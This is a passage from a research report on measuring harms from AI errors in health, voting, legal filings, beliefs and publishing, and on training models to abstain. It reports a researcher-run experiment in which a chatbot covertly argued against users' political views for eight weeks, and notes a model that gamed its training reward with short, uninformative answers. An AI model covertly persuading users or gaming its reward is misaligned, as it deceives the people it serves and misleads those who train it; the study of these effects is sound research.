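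| Who named a relevant condition? | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final response | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first problems arose during the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants had initially given the model only part of the necessary information. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, sometimes giving too much weight to a minor detail or adding a wrong suggestion to a right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

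The second loss came when participants had to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. A doctor would have recognised which suggestions fitted the symptoms.

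The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did. But the groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action, which participants did only about 43 percent of the time overall. That choice usually matters more to a patient's safety than naming the condition. Someone who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage will get help even if they think it is meningitis. The study gives no evidence that the chatbots led people to make worse or better decisions about care, although a difference of a few percentage points could go undetected in groups of this size.

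Nobody in the study was ill, and people in pain may describe their symptoms more fully, or may panic and leave things out. The models tested are also old. A newer model could get more complete information from users by asking better questions, and users could be less likely to miss the right advice if it gave a single clear recommendation. A developer would need to test the model with people to find out. Bean and colleagues tried replacing their participants with simulated patients played by a language model, but the simulated patients got better results than the real people and predicted their performance poorly. Scores on medical exam questions were also poor predictors.

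### What one patient's case can show

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he stayed for three weeks.

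The fourth condition is the clearest here, because bromide caused his illness and he would not have become ill without it. He also said he had acted on what he read. The first condition is less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can be a sensible substitute in some cleaning products, so the missing context may have caused the harm. He was already determined to give up chloride, and without ChatGPT he might have found another bad substitute himself.

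A case like this proves that harm can happen in a particular way, and testers can check other systems for the same problem. It can't show how often such harm happens, because doctors are more likely to write up a rare poisoning than a delayed liver appointment, and nobody publishes a case report when a chatbot prevents harm, such as by persuading someone not to eat bromide.

### Wrong and incomplete answers about voting

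A voter needs the right date, place and documents, and these differ between US states and often between counties. Unlike most health questions, voting questions usually have an official answer that a tester can look up.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search with common questions about registration, polling places, dates, postal voting, candidates and vote counting. It found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's in autumn 2025, when it collected 497 answers covering six states. It found none in another 402 answers collected in January and February 2026, mostly about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

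The second round covered fewer states, and Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links partway through. A list of links can't give a wrong deadline, which may account for some of Google's improvement but doesn't explain ChatGPT's.

Answers without errors could still be incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 percent of its answers about who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in 88.2 percent of its answers about where to vote, but in only 39.4 percent of all its answers. A candidate ChatGPT leaves out will still appear on the ballot, though a voter may not have read about them. Someone who never sees the official website may miss a registration step and be unable to vote.

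The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a harder test in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes the test, which covered ten states chosen partly because their election rules had changed or were in dispute. The institute asked six models 15 practical questions about each state in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. Analysts compared the answers with official information. The table shows the combined results for all six models.

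| Answer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

Nearly all the remaining answers had a correct core but were incomplete or unclear. De la Fuente and colleagues say that the 12 percent of English answers in the last row could meaningfully mislead voters. That figure may be too low, because they classed an answer as incomplete if someone following it could miss a deadline, have a ballot rejected or be turned away. Adding those answers brings the total to 29 percent.

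Accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers to 89 percent of the English questions and 82 percent of the Spanish ones. Meta's Muse Spark did so for 61 and 38 percent, and twice gave the date of the election as 4 November 2026, a day late. Every model did worse in Spanish, so voters who asked in Spanish were more likely to get a bad answer, and some may also find it harder to check official pages in English.

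The models handled false claims about elections much better. When the researchers asked leading questions about topics such as voting by noncitizens, no model endorsed the false claim more than 4 percent of the time. A voter might therefore get a sound answer about election fraud but an outdated one about which identification to bring.

The researchers asked each question only once per language, so small differences between models may be due to chance. They also accessed five of the six models through software for developers, which may behave differently from the apps that voters use.

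Both studies took place months before the November 2026 midterms and neither followed any voters, so they can't show that a chatbot kept anyone from voting. An invented example shows how there could be far fewer lost votes than wrong answers. Suppose 1,000 voters ask a chatbot about voting, and 120 get an outdated or inaccurate answer. If half of them act on it without checking, 60 people are misled. If half of those would otherwise have found the right information, the chatbot made a difference for 30. If one in ten of those 30 can't vote as a result, three votes are lost. The chatbot may also have given the correct deadline to more than three people who would otherwise have missed it.

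To replace these guesses with evidence, researchers could start with people whose ballots officials rejected or whom poll workers turned away. They could ask where each person got their information, read any saved chatbot conversations, and ask people who voted successfully the same questions. Without that second group, they could not tell whether chatbot users were more likely to have problems or made up a large share of all voters.

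### Invented citations in court

When a lawyer cites a case that does not exist, the opposing lawyer has good reason to look it up, and a judge may describe the error in a public decision. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has collected these decisions in a public database since April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 as of 23 November 2026.

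Charlotin finds cases for his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts details from court documents. He includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. An accusation from the other side is not enough, although he includes some cases where a court discussed AI use without confirming it. Most entries involve invented cases, but the database also covers false quotations, misrepresented precedents and other made-up material.

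Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of the 1,492 US entries at that point, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. Many of Charlotin's entries for January 2026 show a self-represented person who received only a warning. A headline reporting over 2,000 "lawyers punished for using AI" would therefore misstate both who was involved and what happened to them.

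Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, used ChatGPT in an appeal against a client's murder conviction and life sentence. He gave it a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other material, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained police testimony that nobody had given and witnesses who did not exist. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that in September 2026 the state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how far AI could invent facts.

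The first two conditions are easy to establish because the court could compare the brief with the trial record, and Aarons had filed the brief. On the third, the court held that he should have verified it, and an accurate summary would not have contained these witnesses. Aarons was worse off because he was fined and found in contempt. The harm to his client is harder to assess because the appeal is still pending. A public defender has taken it over, so the client has had to change lawyers, but the chances of winning may not have fallen.

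Aarons could also have prevented the harm by reading the transcript, so the false output was only one cause of the harm. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made AI-invented citations famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned them, they defended the citations and supplied supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin notes that the judge imposed the $5,000 penalty for this conduct as well as the original error.

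These mistakes also harm other people. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes Judge Linda Kevins of New York, who warned that such errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. In another New York case, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction. The harm from health or voting errors is rarely recorded so exactly.

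### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI, or how many invented citations went unnoticed, so an error rate can't be calculated. The count of known cases also depends on which courts publish their decisions. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is especially good because court information is easier to get there, so the high American total doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

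The same caution applies to comparisons between lawyers and people who represent themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of British cases. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) classifies 64 percent of his entries as involving people representing themselves and 18 percent as involving lawyers. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, and his list includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones.

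Researchers have to set the questions themselves to measure an error rate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time. These rates don't measure how often lawyers filed the hallucinated results, and the tools have changed since.

Even the trend in the number of cases is uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, a fall that Charlotin attributes largely to better AI. That is plausible, but the latest figures are probably incomplete. Subtracting all the 2026 cases from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712, so Charlotin seems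 to have added more than 200 older cases during 2026. A similar increase of about a third would raise the third-quarter count to around 500, and the apparent fall could disappear.

Charlotin doesn't consider the problem a major one. He told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Courts handle far more than 2,334 filings, and many of the errors in his database led only to a warning. But the database can't show how large the problem is, because it contains only errors that a court noticed and discussed.

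### What people would have used instead

The study by Bean and colleagues was the only health study that measured how well people did with their usual sources. Agnoli and colleagues compared the pages cited in AI Overviews with Google's top five ordinary results and found the ordinary results slightly more credible on four of six measures. But they did not score the ordinary results against the physicians' marking schemes. Readers might have found more of the missing warnings if they had opened all five pages, but they might also have stopped after the first.

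Better evidence of benefit comes from clinics where professionals use AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Independent physicians judged that clinicians who had an AI tool to check their work made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI helped run the study, and fewer errors do not guarantee healthier patients, but the study did measure the work of real clinicians with real patients. The clinicians entered the details themselves and could reject a poor suggestion, which members of the public in the British study found hard to do.

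In law, the alternative to AI is often no help at all. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that people representing themselves often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer. Charlotin's database may permanently list a tenant who cites an invented case, but it omits tenants who use a chatbot to write a clear and accurate defence. To weigh the benefits against the harms, researchers could randomly offer AI help to some people without lawyers and not others, then compare how many in each group met their deadlines, raised a valid argument and won.

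The benefits and the harms may also fall on different people. A self-represented person might save thousands of dollars by using a chatbot, while the other side pays a lawyer to search for cases that do not exist. In New Mexico, Aarons would have saved the time it takes to read a trial transcript, but the risk fell largely on a client serving a life sentence.

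## Assessing effects on groups and on public knowledge

Some harms never appear as an individual case, such as a hospital admission or a lost appeal. If image generators keep drawing financial managers as white men, people may come to expect a white man in that job, and a woman who applies for it could face that expectation in every interview. Likewise, a wrong figure that a million people half remember may affect public debate even if none of them acts on it. Researchers have to look for these effects in averages, where they are often small.

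### How a wrong answer could become a lasting belief

In the journal *Science* in 2023, Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane argued that generative AI could distort what people believe in ways that are hard to correct afterwards. Their premises come largely from psychological research that did not involve chatbots:

- People are most open to new information when they are uncertain, which is also when they tend to ask a chatbot. An answer settles the question for them even if it is wrong, and they then give later evidence less weight.
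- People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when the source seems confident and knowledgeable. Even young children do this.
- Human speakers show doubt by pausing or saying "I think", whereas generative models answer fluently whether or not they are right.
- Repetition strengthens belief in a false statement, even one that contradicts what a person already knew.

Kidd and Birhane concluded that many people could come to believe a false or stereotyped output at once, pass it on to each other and keep believing it even after the model is fixed. They also rejected human error rates as a standard for judging AI, because people often show doubt when they make mistakes.

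The premise about doubt is now the least accurate, because chatbots sometimes say they don't know. Steyvers and colleagues also showed that rewording a model's explanations to match its confidence helps people judge them. The objection to human comparisons is also weaker than it looks. An experiment can compare people's beliefs after using a chatbot with their beliefs after asking a person, and the result will include the effect of any pauses and hedges.

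Researchers have since tested how people respond to AI as a source, whether repeated exposure matters and whether the effects last. The premise about uncertainty is harder to test because researchers would have to give the same wrong answer to people who had just asked the question and to people who had not. None of the experiments below did this.

### Errors that continued without the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient was ill. A fictitious AI system suggested an answer for each picture. It was right about 50 of the 60 and wrong about the other ten, which were all 40 percent dark and 60 percent light.

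In the second of three experiments, 100 online participants classified the 60 pictures with the AI's suggestions and 99 did so without them. Both groups then classified 25 more pictures without help. On the kind of picture that the AI got wrong, the assisted group made errors 35 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the others. After the suggestions stopped, the rates were 18 and 5 percent. Only five of the last 25 pictures were of this kind, so the assisted group averaged about two-thirds of an error more per person.

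Two results suggest that the assisted group had learned the AI's error, rather than simply needing time to start paying attention again. They made almost no mistakes on pictures with the opposite split, 60 percent dark and 40 percent light, which should be just as hard. And on new pictures that were exactly half dark and half light, they chose the AI's mistaken answer an average of 2.9 times out of five, compared with 2.2 in the other group.

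Noticing that the AI made mistakes did not protect people from copying them. In the third experiment, 81 percent of the 197 participants noticed mistakes. Participants who worked alone first got 7 percent of the misleading kind of picture wrong, and 37 percent once the AI began making suggestions.

Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated the task with students in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it was wrong 22 percent of the time, fairly close to the true figure of 17 percent. They still got 29 percent of the misleading pictures wrong while using the AI and 19 percent wrong afterwards without it.

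These experiments are good evidence that people can pick up a consistent error from software. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because the imaginary AI showed only the word "positive" or "negative" and the participants had no medical training. The second part followed directly after the first, so the results don't show whether participants would still have made the error the next day.

### A small bias that grew

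*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an image-recognition program that amplified a human bias. Fifty participants looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The program, which was trained on their judgements, chose it 65 percent of the time.

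The program exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. Glickman and Sharot trained it again on correct labels, with 3 percent changed to create a slight lean towards "sad", and it reproduced a 3-point lean. They then trained it on random labels with the same slight lean, and it called every group sad. When the faces don't help predict the label, always guessing the more common label is the best strategy.

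New participants then judged groups of faces, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Over six rounds, the share of groups they called sad before seeing the program's answer rose from 51 to 61 percent. Other participants saw judgements made by people, and some were misled about the source of the judgements.

| Source of the judgements | Description given to participants | Changed their answer when the source disagreed | Rise in "more sad" answers from baseline |
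|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Human | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Human | Human | 11% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

Participants were almost three times as likely to change their answers in response to the same human judgements when they thought the judgements came from AI. This supports Kidd and Birhane's premise about sources that seem knowledgeable, at least for a task that people may expect a computer to do well. The label accounted for only part of the effect, since the program's more biased answers also had more influence than human answers under either label.

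Good judgement spread from algorithms to people in the same way. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After they worked with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage pulled their estimates towards its own about as much, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

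The last experiment, with 100 participants, used Stable Diffusion, which drew white men in 85 percent of its images when asked for a financial manager. Participants first saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then saw sets of three generated images for 1.5 seconds each and repeated the task. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The generated images raised the share by about 7 points relative to the patterns, with a margin of error from 1 to 13 points.

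The brief exposure had a measurable effect, but participants knew that they were looking at AI images of financial managers, so some may have treated the images as a hint about the right answer. The comparison with abstract patterns can't show whether AI images have more influence than equally skewed photographs from a business magazine. Glickman and Sharot also say that further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

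### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot in conditions much closer to everyday use. They built their own, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the researchers divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their mind.

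| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that change | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

Covert argument had little effect partly because it seldom reached people. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But even among people who received the argument, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats suggested that they would encounter the argument more often did so more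 than twice as often as others, but their views did not change more. A brief aside is probably much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject.

Unintended bias can still do harm. A skewed image generator doesn't need an opening in a conversation to introduce its bias, because the bias is in the images it gives everyone who asks for a financial manager. Users may also have no firm opinion to defend. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already thought, pushing some people towards basic income and others away from it, whereas an unintended bias can push everyone in the same direction.

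However, the study gives a reason to expect little effect from a slant that appears only in passing. This chatbot also had the advantage of an instruction to change people's minds, which unintended bias lacks.

A smaller test within the study is closer to an ordinary one-sided answer. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some people a favourable picture and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. This supports the premise that such effects can last, although the chatbot had again been instructed to be one-sided.

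### Whether generated text is indifferent to truth

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "hallucination" is a misleading word for a chatbot's false statements because it suggests that the system usually perceives the world correctly. They preferred "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech made without caring whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The three argued that a language model cannot care about truth and that its designers built it to produce text that looks true. On this view, the term also applies to the model's correct answers because the same process generates them.

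Fisher (2024) makes the best objection in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She agrees that models can bullshit, which she defines as answering a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. But suitable safeguards could prevent this, so the tendency depends on how a particular system works, just as it varies among human speakers. A chatbot makes such an assessment if it drafts "the upper limit is 60", compares this with the laboratory's reference sheet and corrects it.

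Hicks, Humphries and Slater could reply that comparing two texts is not the same as caring about truth. That may be right, but a thermometer doesn't care about the temperature either, and what matters to its users is whether the reading would change if the temperature did. By the same test, the charge of indifference is fair if a chatbot would have given the same upper limit whatever figure was on the reference sheet. If its answer follows the sheet, the user learns little from the charge about whether to trust it.

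### Whose word people believe

A second philosophical claim concerns who loses standing when AI misrepresents people. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used "epistemic injustice" for wrongs that affect people as sources or users of knowledge. One kind occurs when listeners give someone too little credit because of prejudice. Another occurs when a society lacks the concepts to make sense of someone's experience. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, extend the idea to four situations:

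- A model repeats claims that discredit people. At the request of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, ChatGPT wrote that victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting and their families were paid actors.
- People deliberately use a model to make such claims. Users of the forum 4chan circulated a guide to getting racist propaganda past the filters of Microsoft's image generator.
- A model misunderstands an experience or culture. Midjourney put the broad smile of an American group photograph on the faces of Native Americans and feudal Japanese warriors.
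- A model gives some groups worse access to information. GPT-3.5 reported fewer deaths from an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, on average, when the question was in Turkish than when it was in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

The argument is most open to objection in the Parkland example. Kay and colleagues themselves say that this kind of injustice requires people to believe the AI over the person it discredits. But NewsGuard's testers had asked for false stories, and nobody in the test came to doubt a grieving parent. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test was a simulation and treat it as evidence of what could happen. Most audits of outputs likewise don't show that anyone has lost credibility.

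An experiment could fill this gap in the evidence. Participants would read a patient's account of severe pain, and half would also read a chatbot's answer suggesting that such pain is usually minor. Researchers would vary the patient's sex and race. If the chatbot's answer reduced belief in women's accounts more than in men's, the claim would have direct support.

Unequal access is easier to establish because a tester only has to ask the same question in two languages. Examples include the lower accuracy of news answers in Hindi and of voting answers in Spanish. Whether such a gap is an injustice as well as a technical shortcoming depends on its cause. Kay and colleagues blame developers for giving less-used languages low priority, but an audit of answers can't confirm what companies chose to prioritize.

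### Generated errors that return to the web

One model's errors can spread to other models. Mitra and colleagues describe news sites that consist almost entirely of generated text, appear in search results and earn advertising money. A chatbot with retrieval can repeat an error from such a page as soon as a search engine finds it, and later models may learn the error during training. Mitra and colleagues also cite evidence that the text people machine-translate into less-used languages tends to be of low quality, so the problem may be worst in languages with the least good text to outweigh the errors.

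Their account, which they describe as partly speculative, explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how much false information spreads this way. Glickman and Sharot tested only one cycle of their loop, from people to a program and back to people. They did not train a second program on the more biased judgements, so the experiment does not show that errors would keep growing.

Simple arithmetic shows when they would. Let e be the share of false statements in the text used to train one generation of models. For the next generation, the share is

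next e = (1 − g) × h + g × a × e

Here h is the share of false statements in text that people write, and g is the share of new training text that comes from AI. The factor a is the share of false statements in the AI text that people publish, divided by the share in the text the models learned from. If a is 1.5, the share is 50 percent higher in the published AI text. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that h is 2 percent.

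| Training text from AI (g) | Factor (a) | Share of false statements in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | Settles at 2.5% |
| 60% | 1.5 | Settles at 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | Keeps rising |
| 30% | 0.5 | Settles at 1.6% |

Errors grow without limit only if *g* multiplied by *a* is at least 1. Below that, fresh human text limits their growth, although errors can still become several times more common than before. If models make fewer errors than the text they learned from, or people correct the output before publishing it, the loop makes the web more accurate. Measuring *a* for particular subjects would therefore be more informative than counting AI-written pages.

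### The same slant for many people

Errors from many independent sources partly cancel out. If 100 newspapers each lean 5 points in a random direction, their average lean will typically be about 5/√100, or half a point. If all their readers switched to a single chatbot with a lean of 5 points, the average lean would be the full 5 points.

A shift of one percentage point among ten million voters is 100,000 votes. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 1 point and warn that an effect this small could matter in a close election, but their estimate is also compatible with no effect.

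Real newspapers copy one another, so their errors cancel out less than in the example. AI systems also don't all share the same slant. When asked for "a human being", GPT Image 1.5 drew almost only men, while Gemini drew mostly women. A company can also correct a popular model for all its users at once, which nobody could do for 100 newspapers. When there are few suppliers, each mistake therefore does more harm, but fixing it also does more good.

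### Publishers that lose readers

AI systems depend on websites that cost money to run. Mitra and colleagues describe a "paradox of reuse", in which search companies use a site's content to answer questions and stop sending it the visitors who helped to support it. The click experiment by Agarwal and Sen showed that AI Overviews reduce visits. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6 percent of the pages cited in Overviews carried display advertising, so many publishers also lose income when they lose visits. Google's own advertisements continued to appear on the same results pages.

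The size of the loss varies. Xu and colleagues cite a study that estimated that AI Overviews reduced visits to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. They also cite a survey by Digital Content Next, an association of publishers, in which the median member's visits from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were 10 percent lower than a year earlier. Members have an interest in the issue, and visits can fall for other reasons. The travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic dropped by 90 percent, but one extreme case is weak evidence about publishers in general.

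The 38 percent reduction in Agarwal and Sen's experiment applies only to searches that show an Overview. A site that gets half its visitors from Google, and half of those from such searches, would lose 0.5 × 0.5 × 38, or 9.5 percent of its visitors. A site that relies on subscribers would lose less.

There is strong evidence that websites are losing visits, but the claim that the public will know less as a result is still a prediction. It is plausible for subjects that only one or two outlets cover, such as a town council, but losing a few websites would make no difference to public knowledge of widely published facts, such as the capital of France. Researchers could test the prediction by following towns whose local paper lost most of its search traffic and checking whether chatbots' answers about those towns got worse.

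### The case against alarm

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They responded to the common worries that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and tailored to each reader. More misinformation would have little effect, they argued, because there is already far more than people read, and those who do read it mostly seek it out. They also expected little effect from more convincing misinformation, because people who spread falsehoods could already produce convincing ones and reliable outlets can use the same tools. Tailored messages would still have to reach people and change their minds, and earlier research had found that political messages seldom have large effects.

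The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports their point about reach. They also cite an analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September 2026, in which about 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. The 21-point shift from a single open conversation is harder to reconcile with a general claim that persuasion has little effect. The headline of an article Simon published in September 2026 described AI as a "worryingly-good persuader" but included advice not to panic yet.

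The 2023 argument mainly concerns falsehoods that people spread on purpose. It applies less well to a chatbot's own mistakes, since the woman who asks about her ALT result may get misinformation without looking for it. In her case, the better sceptical argument is that chatbots might leave people no worse informed than the sources they would otherwise use.

In a survey published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, about 13 percent of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 general election. The institute also ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues either by talking to an AI system or by searching the internet. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones by about the same amount. Most audits lack this comparison with search, and the result is strong evidence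 against the idea that replacing search with chatbots must misinform the public.

AI can also change people's existing beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Kidd and Birhane may therefore have overstated how hard false beliefs are to correct, at least in conversations designed to correct them. However, people who don't suspect that an answer was wrong have no reason to start such a conversation.

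Average results like those from the British trials can hide harm. If a chatbot teaches people nine true things and one false one, their overall knowledge improves, but everyone who asked also picks up the false belief. The trials also tested political knowledge using statements that are either true or false. Such a test would not detect a change in who people picture as a financial manager, so it can't show whether skewed portrayals affect how people treat one another.

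## Choosing changes that reduce error and misplaced trust

Several changes could stop a woman with an ALT of 36 from wrongly believing her result is normal. The developer could train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the limit, or supply the laboratory's reference sheet. The developer could also add a question about her sex before the answer, or a button beside the answer for checking it. Each change addresses a different failure and has its own drawback.

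### Training models to abstain

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had models answer each practice question several times and reinforced the responses that scored above the average for that question. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns −1, a model gains nothing by saying "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer. *TruthRL* instead gave abstentions 0 points. The table shows average results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on four sets of factual questions. The abstention figures are calculated from the other two.

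| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no retrieval | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Trained with no credit for abstaining, no retrieval | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Trained to abstain, no retrieval | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Original, with retrieval | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Trained to abstain, with retrieval | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

Without retrieval, abstention training removed almost 12 wrong answers for every right answer lost, but the model then declined more than two-thirds of the questions. With retrieval, the share of right answers fell by only one percentage point. Larger models store more facts and should need to decline less, so these percentages don't apply to them.

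*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to long answers. A response earned 1 point if nothing in it contradicted a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. In biographies written by another small model, Qwen3-8B, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The model also kept its skills in mathematics and coding.

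This kind of training can go wrong. When Chen and colleagues loosened the limit on how far the model could drift from its original behaviour, it earned points by giving very short, uninformative answers. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a model that gets most practice questions wrong early on learns to decline before it has learned to answer, and stops improving.

Users may not welcome the caution either. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses. They were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. A company that tunes its chatbot on satisfaction ratings could therefore undo its abstention training. Optimizing for accuracy on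 tests that lack the open rubrics Kalai and colleagues propose could do the same. People asking about their own medicines might be more satisfied with a refusal than these participants were. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an assistant for policy research, one user called "I don't know" "half of the answer", while another said they would just use Google.

Developers who can't retrain a model can instruct it to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. Hintsanen tested this on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (2026). The instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's unsupported answers from 38 percent to none, but the model also declined one of the ten questions it could have answered. Hintsanen also tested a separate program that blocked answers when the model's repeated attempts disagreed or had little in common with the supplied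 text. The program blocked no good answers, but when two sources conflicted, it let through 70 percent of GPT-4o-mini's unsupported answers because the model kept choosing the same source.

### Better retrieval and curated evidence

Abstaining avoids an error but leaves the question unanswered. Retrieval can supply the answer if the search finds the right page. Retrieval raised Qwen's share of right answers from 22.7 to 38.6 percent and lowered its share of wrong ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, another small model that Wei and colleagues tested, right answers rose from 32.1 to 37.7 percent, but wrong answers also rose, from 53.1 to 54.1 percent, because the model abstained less often. A page on roughly the right subject may give a model enough material to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right.

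In the test of chatbots on BBC news, most errors came from searches that found too little or the wrong article. Improving the search should therefore help more than improving how the model reads articles. For Hindi, this could mean making sure the system searches Hindi news outlets.

Developers can also choose the evidence in advance. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. Each F1 score combines how often the model was right when it used a rating with what share of the claims that deserved that rating received it.

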